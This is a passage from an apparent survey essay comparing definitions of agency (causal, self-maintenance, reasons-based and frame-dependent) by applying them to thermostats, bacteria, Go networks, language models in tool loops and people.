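To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose that somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room whenever it is on. The thermostat keeps its three-line rule. In the room's equation, only one sign changes:

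$$T_{\text{next}} = T - 0.02\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) - 0.6\,h$$

The room starts at 19 °C, with 5 °C outside and the device on. In ten minutes it loses 0.28 °C to the outside air and another 0.6 °C to the device, which brings it to 18.12 °C. That is too cold, so the thermostat leaves the device on. The room falls below freezing after four hours and forty minutes, reaches −22.6 °C after a day, and keeps getting closer to −25 °C, where the heat leaking in from outside balances the cooling. If the device had stayed off, the room would have settled at 5 °C.

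If a thermostat's heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on whenever the room was cold. Nothing in the thermostat can replace that rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that by itself it is not an agent. It can correct for a cold front or an open window only because "heat when it's cold" is still a good policy in those conditions. Control theorists count a system as purposeful if its policy corrects errors such as a room being too cold, but the causal definition also requires something that corrects errors in the policy.

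If the thermostat's designers had known that the device it controls would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to switch the device on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

Some thermostats could pass the test without their designers' help. *EcoNet* (2025) describes a simulated thermostat that starts with no information about how its house heats up and cools down. By day 40, it keeps the room as close to the target as a version that had the correct model from the start. The simulation didn't include a reversed heater, but a thermostat that kept learning in this way could presumably detect one, provided it could revise its estimate of the heater's effect. A thermostat that re-estimates heat loss after someone insulates the loft would still fail if its designer had fixed the heater's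 effect at plus 0.6.

### When training stops

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about systems that learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat as an example of this kind of learning. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold, because that earns more reward. If the heater had cooled the room during training, the thermostat would have learned the opposite policy.

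If training stops before someone reverses the heater, however, the learned thermostat fails just as the ordinary one does, because its policy no longer changes. So Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't.

Under the causal definition, a Go network whose training is over is not an agent. Suppose the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. The network would keep surrounding territory and lose, but if its developers retrained it under the new rules, it would learn to avoid territory. Under the intentional stance, by contrast, the network counts as an agent even without retraining.

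The definition makes sense only if "policy" means the rule a system is following at present, which its own memory may change, rather than its complete program. If "policy" meant the complete program, even a learning system would have a frozen policy, because its method of learning can stay the same throughout. For example, a thermostat's code might never change but include an instruction to run the heater for ten minutes every morning and, if the room gets colder than it would have with the heater off, swap "on" and "off" in the usual rule. This thermostat adapts to a reversed heater by changing its everyday rule, while its complete program stays the same.

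### A language model within one conversation

Language models make this distinction matter. A developer fixes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, before anyone uses it. But what it does next also depends on its *context*, the text of the session so far. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the policy as

$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, C_t)$$

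where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the task, and $C_t$ for the record of earlier attempts. The policy changes as the record grows, though $\theta$ doesn't. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition and accept this as a form of adaptation. They say that a language model adapts through its context, while a thermostat doesn't adapt at all.

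Whether a model adapts to the effects of its actions is a harder question. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical reward after each answer, then showed them all their earlier answers and rewards before the next attempt. The answers improved as the record grew, and the researchers concluded that the models were learning from reward without any change to their weights.

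Kwon and colleagues tested this by changing the rewards. They let models attempt programming and science tasks repeatedly, and as in the earlier work, the models improved. Then they flipped the scores, so that good attempts got low scores and bad ones got high scores. The models improved almost as much. Random scores, or no scores, also made little difference. In another test, six small and mid-sized models each saw a fixed set of earlier attempts at programming problems. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, only 14 showed an improvement that depended on the true scores. In 133 the model improved regardless, and in 213 it didn't improve.

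These models mostly carried on as before when the scores were flipped, a change that looks a lot like moving the cheese. But they also had the task description, so the scores weren't their only guide to the goal. A programmer who knew what a task required might also ignore a failing score on a correct program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models weren't learning much from reward, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't adjust if their commands started to have different effects.

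Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that language models carry out by typing commands into a computer, and changed something that a successful solution relied on. For example, a folder where a model would normally save its work might no longer accept new files. They kept the task the same and didn't tell the model about the change.

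On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 97.0% of the time before the changes and 74.5% afterward. The average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made a known solution fail, and checked that successful attempts involved adapting to them. So the models often adapted within one session, though they also often failed to. GPT-5.5 had an advantage, because the researchers used it to create the changed tasks and kept only those it could solve at least once. Telling the models what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss. That version of the test is closer to the definition, which concerns what a system would do if it knew its actions had different effects.

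The verdict on frozen policies therefore applies only partly to a language model in a loop. The model can revise what it does when a command stops working, which the Go network can't do when the rules change. But the change lasts only while the record of it stays in the context. Some systems also update their weights while in use, so their policies aren't frozen. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares 14 ways of adapting a small model through its context, its weights or both, and finds that adding one method of updating the weights improved the average result under every way of managing the context.

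### What a mouse can know

We can tell a person that a heater now cools, but a mouse needs another way to find out about a change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the grid repeatedly with the new probabilities. If it keeps going right, it will get cheese in about three rounds out of ten instead of seven, and may start trying the left. The experimenter waits until the mouse's behavior stops changing, then watches many more rounds to find its policy. Changing the probabilities for a single round doesn't test the policy, because the mouse learns only from earlier rounds.

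This gives "informed" a meaning that doesn't depend on language, but if a system doesn't adapt, we could always say that it wasn't really informed. The thermostat in the freezing room receives plenty of evidence, since every reading is lower than the last while the device is on, but it has no way to use that evidence. If being informed required understanding, no thermostat could ever be informed, and we couldn't say what one would do if it were. It is better to give each system the same long exposure to the new conditions and count what it learns from them as part of the result.

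The assumption of long exposure fits mice better than people. In a critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov points out that people can change their policy after a single event. Someone who feels cold air coming out of a heater will turn it off that evening, without needing repeated exposure. This makes the line between a one-off event and a change of mechanism much less clear than the mathematics requires. Leventov also objects that a mechanism nobody can intervene on may exist only in the modeller's imagination.

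### How far back the creation process goes

Including the process that created a system may make too many things count as agents. Whoever set the heater's timer to run every other hour would have chosen another schedule if the heater had cooled the room. The timer and that person together therefore count as an agent, as the thermostat and its designers do, although the timer senses nothing. Even the rock can qualify if a plumber picked it because it fitted the pipe, since the plumber would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe. Two identical rocks in identical pipes would then be classified differently if only one had been chosen for its fit.

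Leventov adds that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and will find it strange to call a system plus the history of its creation an agent. Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

Kenton and colleagues' case for considering how a system is made is strongest when its training never stops. Everitt and several others had earlier proposed a way to keep systems that recommend articles or videos from nudging people toward extreme views. The system would choose content by *predicted* clicks, based on a model of each person's opinions before they saw the recommendation, so it would seem to gain nothing from changing anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can fail if the predictions come from past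 clicks. If people started reacting to recommendations differently, the click data would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system would still be adapting to how it influenced people, but someone who looked only at the finished policy would miss this.

When the definition is applied to living things, one question is whether the creation process includes evolution. In a comment on the definition, the researcher Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that people would have evolved different reflexes in a different kind of world. In that sense, he said, a reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution", and so does the ant's decision to fight.

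Natural selection responds to consequences. If glucose became poisonous to a species of bacteria, those that swam toward it would die, and the survivors' descendants might avoid it. But if that is enough to make the bacteria agents by proxy, then so is every organism, organ and reflex. People also evolved, so everything they make is an agent by proxy too, at one more step removed. This excludes little besides things like falling stones, so we learn very little about something by calling it an agent by proxy.

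Everitt offered a better distinction, though he called his thoughts on it half-developed. *Proper agents* adapt by themselves, while other things only inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An ant probably isn't quite a proper agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, from the same research group, say the difference is partly speed, because a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur.

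### The future influencing the past

Evolution does not predict the future, but Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of agents, considers prediction essential to being an agent. His *Saving Time* (2021) describes an agent as "a mechanism through which the future is able to affect the past". Such a system predicts where its possible actions would lead and chooses among them on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first.

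No information travels backward in time because, as Garrabrant explains, an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice and the real consequences come after it. A mouse with an outdated model will go to the wrong square.

Kenton and colleagues say that their definition closely matches Garrabrant's. In their graph of the mouse, the choice comes before the cheese, but the link between the mechanisms points the other way, from how the cheese is distributed to how the mouse chooses. The two definitions still differ on simple learners. A mouse that switched to the left only because it had stopped finding cheese on the right, without any model of the future, would pass Kenton and colleagues' test but not Garrabrant's.

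The difference shrinks for a system that adapts well to many kinds of change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a doctor who adjusts treatments as the patients' conditions change. An outsider who intervenes on the conditions and watches how the treatments change can work out which conditions cause which, without observing the conditions directly. In simulations, this method was quite accurate even when the doctor's choices were somewhat worse than optimal. Doing well across enough different situations therefore requires something like a model of what causes what, though a single successful switch, like the mouse's, is much weaker evidence of one.

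### Alone or with their makers

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, frozen policies and people. The other verdicts come from applying their definition.

| System | By itself | Together with what made it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its designers |
| Bacterium | Probably not | Yes, if evolution counts |
| Go network, training over | No | Yes, with its training process |
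| Language model in a loop with tools | Partly, within a session | Yes, with its training process |
| Person | Yes | Yes |

The stone fails in both columns because nothing selected how it falls based on where it lands. It would fall in exactly the same way if landing on the ground had some other effect.

A bacterium follows an inherited rule to keep swimming while glucose is increasing. It would probably keep following the rule even if the glucose were harming it, much as the thermostat keeps cooling a frozen room.

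People meet this definition most easily, because we can tell them that the effects of their actions have changed and they usually adjust. But someone may keep pressing a lift button long after learning that it isn't connected to anything. Kenton and colleagues say only that humans would *usually* adapt, though their main theorem assumes agents that always do.

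## Narrower definitions that require life or reasons

A thermostat's rule comes from its designers, and its set point comes from whoever turns the dial. Defenders of the causal definition respond by counting the designers as part of the agent. Many biologists and philosophers conclude instead that the thermostat has no goals of its own and so isn't an agent.

Narrower definitions of agency exclude thermostats on different grounds. Some require an agent to keep itself in existence, on the view that only a thing that does so can have goals of its own. Others require an agent to act for reasons, which usually means acting on beliefs and desires.

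### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start by describing an agent as a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment, which they expect few people to dispute. They turn this description into three conditions and require an agent to meet all of them.

*Individuality* means that the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, as a living cell does by making the membrane that separates it from the water around it. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A thermostat's boundary also depends on who draws it. An engineer who sells only the control unit may treat the heater as part of the environment, while a landlord treats both as one device.

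Barandiaran and colleagues support this condition with an argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas. If every agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, the observer needs another observer, and so on without end. The argument shows that some things must have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, but not that every agent must.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity, not just something that forces act on. This is hard to define precisely. It can't require the system to supply the energy, because a gliding bird steers while the wind carries it. (Rosenblueth and colleagues classed soaring as passive because the bird doesn't supply the energy.) Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent.

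Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a change in the conditions under which the system and its environment interact:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S, E) \qquad\qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S, E)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that determine how they affect each other. These two equations treat both sides alike. An agent can also, at certain times, use its own state to change one of the conditions, $p$:

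$$\Delta p = H(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The ground holds a diver up until the diver's leg muscles push off, and from then on gravity causes nearly all of the motion. Someone who slips falls the same way without having brought the fall about.

A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, since it controls whether the heater heats the room. But a modeller could also treat the heater's state as an ordinary variable in the room's equation, and then the asymmetry disappears. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the choice between these descriptions is often the modeller's and that they would like a more principled test.

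*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm that comes from the system itself. In simple cases, "norm" and "goal" mean the same thing here. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's own body, but it isn't an action, because it serves no norm of theirs. An agent can fail to meet its norm, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A thermostat lacks normativity because its norm comes from its owner. A room at 15 °C is too cold for the owner, but nothing about the thermostat makes 20 °C better for it than 15 °C.

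A system can satisfy its own norms without acting. For example, a kitten's temperature may stay within the range it needs to survive because its mother moves closer to warm it.

### One definition that yields all three

Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions into a single definition. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would run down if isolated. The agent also adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

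The network is the individual, its norms are whatever it needs to continue, and the adjustments provide the asymmetry. A candle flame partly meets this definition, because its heat melts the wax that fuels it. But the flame doesn't do anything different when the wax runs low, so it isn't an agent.

They regard life as sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its surroundings to survive. They don't regard it as necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity might also form networks that sustain themselves. Barandiaran (2025) later restated the view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, writing that agents differ from the rest of physics in having actions in place of events, norms in place of laws, and goals in place of equilibria. On this view, the ball that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl reaches an equilibrium rather than a goal.

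### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimeter long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When its motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight *run*. When one or more motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, which leaves it pointing in a largely random direction. In 1972 the biophysicists Howard Berg and Douglas Brown tracked single cells under a microscope and found that a typical run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

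The cell can change how long its next run lasts but can't choose the run's direction. It compares the glucose level over roughly the last second with the level over the three seconds before that. Its receptors respond quickly to a change in glucose, and a slower chemical reaction then resets their sensitivity. This delay works as a short memory. If the level is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer.

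This is enough to move the cell toward food. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter) per second, and each tumble leaves it equally likely to head up or down the trail. If runs up the trail last 1.5 seconds and runs down it last 1 second, one of each takes the cell 30 micrometers forward and 20 back. Two tumbles add 0.2 seconds, so the cell gains 10 micrometers in 2.7 seconds. At that rate it gets about 220 micrometers closer in a minute, more than a hundred times its own length.

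The bacterium does this without any information about where it is, and only an observer sees a trail. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that from the bacterium's own point of view, its environment is just one quantity that rises and falls.

Failure has consequences for the bacterium that it doesn't have for the thermostat. The cell constantly uses energy, and its proteins and membrane need replacing. If it keeps heading away from food, it will eventually be unable to make new parts, and then there will be no bacterium. If a lamp beside the sensor leaves the room at 17 °C, the thermostat is in exactly as good a condition as before. Its owner could switch it off for a year and it would still work. (Laboratories also keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and revive it, so the contrast applies to a bacterium warm enough to be active.)

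But the bacterium's steering is less closely tied to its survival than this suggests. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it can't use as food. Mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim toward it, because their receptors detect the chemical whether or not it benefits the cell. *E. coli* also has a sensor that responds to the cell's energy supply, so part of its steering does depend on the cell's condition.

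Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism. They think a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's present state acts more like an outside constraint, and they leave the status of reflexes open. Much of what *E. coli* does looks like such a reflex. Evolution fixed its rule, as an engineer fixed the thermostat's. The remaining difference is that the bacterium's existence depends on how well its rule works.

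### Dretske on machines, plants and animals

The philosopher Fred Dretske set a higher standard in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), based on whether the meaning of something inside a system explains what the system does. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The strip's bend carries information about the temperature. But that information explains only why an engineer connected the strip to the switch, so the thermostat has no reason of its own for closing the switch.

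Plants are in the same position, with evolution in place of the engineer. The scarlet gilia, a wildflower, produces paler flowers in midsummer, when the hummingbirds that pollinate it leave and moths take over. Something inside the plant triggers the change at the right time because this helped the plant's ancestors to reproduce, so the individual plant never had to learn anything.

By contrast, a bird that gets sick from eating a monarch butterfly learns to avoid monarchs and also the harmless viceroy, which looks similar. The sight of such a butterfly then controls the bird's behavior because of what that sight meant in the bird's own past. On Dretske's account, the bird has its own reason to leave the butterfly alone, even when it mistakes a viceroy for a monarch.

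Dretske's account therefore separates having one's own reasons from being alive. A plant is alive and maintains itself but isn't an agent, and neither is a bacterium that follows an inherited rule. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that learned on its own that its heater had begun to cool the room could more plausibly be said to act on what it had learned than the plant could, though to be an agent it would still need something like a desire.

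### Producing one's own controls

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also hold that a thermostat's purpose comes from its user or designer. In their view, an organism's purposes come from within because its parts help maintain the organism that makes them, an arrangement they call *closure*. For example, the enzymes that control a cell's chemistry are products of that chemistry. A thermostat and its room form a loop, but the loop doesn't produce the sensor or the switch.

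Closure gives a system autonomy, but López-Díaz and Gershenson require more for agency. An agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment based on what may happen next. It can do this without a separate device for making predictions. The parts of a cell act, decay and get replaced at different speeds, so traces of its past can prepare it for a change before the change has fully arrived.

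Some critics object to defining an agent as a system that robustly returns to some preferred state, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable behavior. They cite Barandiaran and colleagues as an example of this kind of definition. The criticism is sound, but it doesn't apply to Barandiaran and colleagues, who also require that the norms come from the system itself.

*The Embodied Hijack* similarly places thermostats and language models at the lowest level of its scale of system organization, because neither maintains its own boundary or has a stake in its own persistence. It places bacteria one level higher.

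### A robot that guards its battery

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low seems to meet much of this standard. It regulates what it does to keep running, and it stops if this regulation fails.

A defender of self-maintenance can reply that a flat battery doesn't harm the robot, because its wheels and circuits don't depend on its activity and it will work again once somebody charges it. But if engineers improved the robot until it also replaced its worn wheels, repaired its circuits and made the parts it needed, at some point it would become a network of processes that would run down without one another. Barandiaran and colleagues would then have to count it as an agent, and their definition allows this because it doesn't require life. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise allow for synthetic agents that aren't alive.

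One could still object that the robot protects itself only because somebody designed it to, so the goal belongs to the designer, however much the robot depends on reaching it. Synthetic bacteria make this hard to accept. In 2010 a team led by the biologist Craig Venter put a chemically synthesized genome into a cell, which then grew and divided under that genome's control. The team had copied most of the genome from a natural bacterium, and according to López-Díaz and Gershenson nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. But if somebody did, that cell would starve without food just as a natural one does, and it would be odd to say that only the natural one was looking for food on its own behalf.

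People also get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* accounts for this with a category of delegated agents. It classes the thermostat as only a delegated *system*, but not because somebody else chose its set point.

"Its own goal" can therefore mean a goal that nobody else gave the system, or a goal whose failure harms the system. The repaired and self-repairing robot has its own goals only in the second sense. That sense seems more useful, because we can check it by examining the robot as it is now. Two identical robots would break down in the same way even if one was built in a factory and the other formed by chance when lightning struck a scrapyard.

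But survival can't always be what is at stake. A hunger striker pursues a goal that could be fatal, and someone doing a crossword can give up without any risk to their life. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that norms can also come from habits, social life or a person's sense of identity, and that the threat to the system can be indirect. This covers the hunger striker, who might say that giving in would mean no longer being the same person. But it is much harder to say what stops existing when someone gives up on a crossword than when a bacterium runs out of food.

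### Davidson on acting for a reason

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard modern account of action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). In his example, someone who has come home flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that somebody is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The person's reason for it consists of a desire to have the light on and a belief that flipping the switch would turn it on.

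Someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson's solution is that a person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. In *Agency* (1971) he added that a person is the agent of an event if what they do is intentional under at least one description. So if someone intentionally turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler, alerting the prowler is also something they did.

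A thermostat also flips a switch, which heats a room and raises a bill. For Davidson, the event isn't intentional under any of these descriptions, because the thermostat has no beliefs. The three beliefs McCarthy ascribed to it wouldn't qualify. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argued that a belief makes sense only among many other beliefs, and that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. He thought this required language, so in his view dogs and newborn babies don't act for reasons either.

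Davidson found a gap in the causal part of his account. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement they would have justified, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

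### Frankfurt's spider and Burge's single cells

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued against Davidson that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever came before. A driver coasting downhill may touch nothing for a while, yet he remains in control because he is ready to brake or steer. Davidson's climber didn't act, because he was never guiding his fingers.

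Guiding a movement doesn't require reasons. Frankfurt compares a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy moves with strings. The legs could move in the same way both times, but only the free spider is moving them. Frankfurt concludes that humans aren't the only agents, and that an account of action that applies only to creatures with sophisticated thoughts leaves out what people and spiders share.

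"Ready to correct it if necessary" also seems to describe a thermostat. Frankfurt rules out that reading by distinguishing what an agent guides from what a mechanism inside the agent guides. A person's pupils usefully widen in dim light, but the person isn't widening them. The distinction works well for people and spiders, because they have many mechanisms and only some of them guide the whole creature. It is hard to apply to a thermostat, which has only one mechanism.

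Tyler Burge's *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) counts even simpler creatures as agents. On his account, the simplest kind of action is coordinated behavior by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behavior and serves its needs. A spider is acting when it eats a fly, but not when it digests it. Burge includes some single-celled creatures, such as the paramecium, which swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. It has no beliefs and, in his view, no perception.

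Burge excludes the thermostat because it isn't an organism with needs, which is roughly why Barandiaran and colleagues exclude it, so the argument about reasons ends up similar to the one about self-maintenance. Philosophers who require reasons in Davidson's sense don't count even dogs as agents. Those willing to include spiders have trouble justifying the exclusion of anything simpler.

### The case for deliberation

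Someone can still hold that the kind of agency worth naming requires much more. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires that an agent be able to build a model of its world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Take someone deciding whether to walk to campus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10, and the exercise is worth 5. Walking therefore comes to −5 in the rain and 5 in dry weather:

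$$0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 5 = -3$$

If the value of taking the bus is more than −3, this person should take it. Deliberating this way requires a copy of the world-model for each option, one in which the person walks and one in which they ride. The paper's main argument depends on this need for copies, because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

Its case for the three conditions draws on several fields. Philosophers of free will commonly treat weighing alternatives as central. In an experiment by Kulakova and colleagues, people felt most in control when they could choose between actions with different outcomes. No table of responses could cover a complicated environment, so a successful system has to represent how its actions affect what it cares about.

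The experiment is weak support because it measured only how much people *feel* like agents. The point about tables is stronger, but it shows only that agents with difficult tasks need models. A thermostat's task is easy enough for three lines of rules. According to the paper, other fields may need other concepts of agency, so it doesn't really contradict the engineers.

These conditions don't exclude every thermostat, either. The utility-based thermostat that weighs the cost of fuel against the chance of its owner coming home would meet all three, because they require a kind of calculation that a cheap chip can do.

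List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires beliefs and desires, as Davidson does, but sets a more practical test for them. List defines an *intentional agent* as an entity that can act toward goals on the basis of such states. The test is whether we have good explanatory reasons to view something that way, and it applies equally to people, animals and machines. Being made of mindless parts doesn't show that a computer isn't an agent, because a person is made of trillions of equally mindless cells.

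List writes about free will, which he says requires intentional agency, alternatives to choose from, and control over one's actions. He leaves open whether any current AI system qualifies. A thermostat probably isn't an intentional agent by his test, because its mechanism already explains what it does. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, similarly wants AI researchers to reserve "agent" for systems that things can be "up to".

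### Reasons as a late development

People often act without weighing reasons. A tennis player has no time to compare the consequences of different returns, and a toddler who reaches for a cup couldn't give a reason for it. If these are actions, then acting for reasons may be an elaborate form of something much older than reasoning.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* applies this argument to thermostats. In its version, true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from very simple ones, and a circuit that holds a quantity steady is an ideal candidate for the simplest, the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. The argument makes it plausible that human goals evolved from something simpler, but it doesn't show that the simpler thing was itself a goal. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they were used for flying.

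The psychologist Michael Tomasello also starts from control. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he writes that organisms can't be prepared in advance for everything that might happen to them, so some have evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them and check whether their actions are working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he recommends that AI researchers study these organisms. He argues that the animals on the evolutionary line to humans had a series of distinct and increasingly complex architectures for agency, and that humans then added shared agency, which they coordinate through language.

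Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned summary of that paper, attributes to it the claim that a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent and a large language model isn't, because the thermostat acts to close the gap between the room's temperature and its goal, while the language model only responds to prompts. According to the summary, Tomasello allows that future systems might qualify if they can perceive and act in a virtual environment.

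If that is his claim, it fits a chatbot that answers one question and then waits for another much better than it fits a language model running in a loop. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes a model that only turns prompts into responses from an agent, which puts the same model in a lasting loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also uses the closed loop to separate agents from single calls to a model. A model that keeps editing a program until it passes all its tests is correcting errors, as the thermostat does. So the qualifying systems that the summary places in the future are already in use.

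### What a loop adds to a language model

A language model run in a loop meets a control theorist's definition of an agent more easily than a definition that requires self-maintenance. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions from 2009 to language models. They call a model a "library-that-talks" and find that it fails individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals, and it partly fails asymmetry because it acts only when somebody prompts it.

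They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers give a model similar aids, including tools, stored notes, plans and checks on its own output. These aids help a lot with asymmetry, since a model in a loop can take hundreds of steps after a single request, but they don't help at all with the other two conditions. If the model fails to book the train, the user misses a trip, but the model's weights don't change.

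A loop matters more under definitions that require reasons. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes *language agents*, which store their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files as ordinary sentences. In one well-known example, such agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, where each records what happens around it and uses that record to decide what to do. If we changed a sentence in an agent's file from "the shop is open" to "the shop is closed", the agent would probably go somewhere else.

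That is close to Davidson's requirement that a belief and a desire together cause an action. A sentence in a file may not be a belief by itself, but it could count as one if the whole system uses it as a believer would, for example by drawing conclusions from it and dropping it when the evidence changes. Davidson also required that a believer understand what it is to be mistaken. This is harder to check, because a model trained on human writing can talk fluently about being mistaken whether or not it understands the concept.

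### The six systems

The verdict on the bacterium comes from Barandiaran and colleagues, and the one on the language model comes from Barandiaran and Almendros. Most of the others come from applying the definitions.

| System | Barandiaran and colleagues | Dretske | Davidson | Burge | Deliberation with a world-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No, it doesn't maintain itself | No, the reasons were its designer's | No | No, it has no needs | No, though an upgraded one could |
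| Bacterium | Yes, if its steering depends on its metabolism | No, it inherited its rule | No | Probably | No |
| Go network, training over | No | Arguable, because it learned | No | No | No, if it only turns positions into moves |
| Language model in a loop with tools | No | Arguable, because it learned | Only if its words express beliefs | No | Yes, when it compares options |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

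On Dretske's account, the Go network has a better claim to agency than the bacterium does. During training, the network's inner states came to control its moves because of how those moves turned out, much as the bird learned from experience to avoid monarchs. When its policy freezes, the network stops being an agent on the causal definition, but on Dretske's account it keeps whatever reasons it acquired, because they depend on its history. It is doubtful whether the network has a desire, since the developers chose what counted as a reward.

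Even the last row holds only for adults. A newborn maintains itself and has needs, so Burge can count it as an agent from the start, as can Barandiaran and colleagues. On Davidson's view, it becomes an agent only as it learns to talk.

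## Whether agency lies in the system or in the description

Two people who know everything about a thermostat could disagree about whether it is an agent, without either being wrong, if they define "agent" differently. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this could happen even if they use the same definition.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from a definition adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. The paper argues that checking each of these four properties first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. It calls the four choices together a *reference frame* and claims that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to one.

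### Four choices about a thermostat

What a thermostat does depends on where the person describing it draws its boundary. If the heater is part of the thermostat, its action is to warm the air, but if the heater belongs to the environment, its action is only to send an electrical signal. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. The same choice arises for a language model in a loop, whose boundary could include only the model's weights or also its tools and the record of the session.

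This argument about boundaries is not very strong by itself, because two people who draw different boundaries are talking about different things and so may not be disagreeing. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

It is also unclear whether the thermostat switches the heater on or the cold air makes it do so. Here Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say that their causal test for agents depends on which variables the model includes. By that test, a model contains an agent if it includes the thermostat's designers, but not if it starts when the thermostat leaves the factory.

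In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) goes further and writes that agency "refers to a manner of description" of events. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether that is a person pushing a piston or wind driving air down a mountain. We can call either the person or the wind an agent because we aren't asking what made them move. But Rovelli also thinks agency has a physical basis. When a person unpredictably picks one of $N$ options, the choice produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information. He argues that producing this information requires an increase in entropy, so nothing could choose in this way in a world at a uniform temperature.

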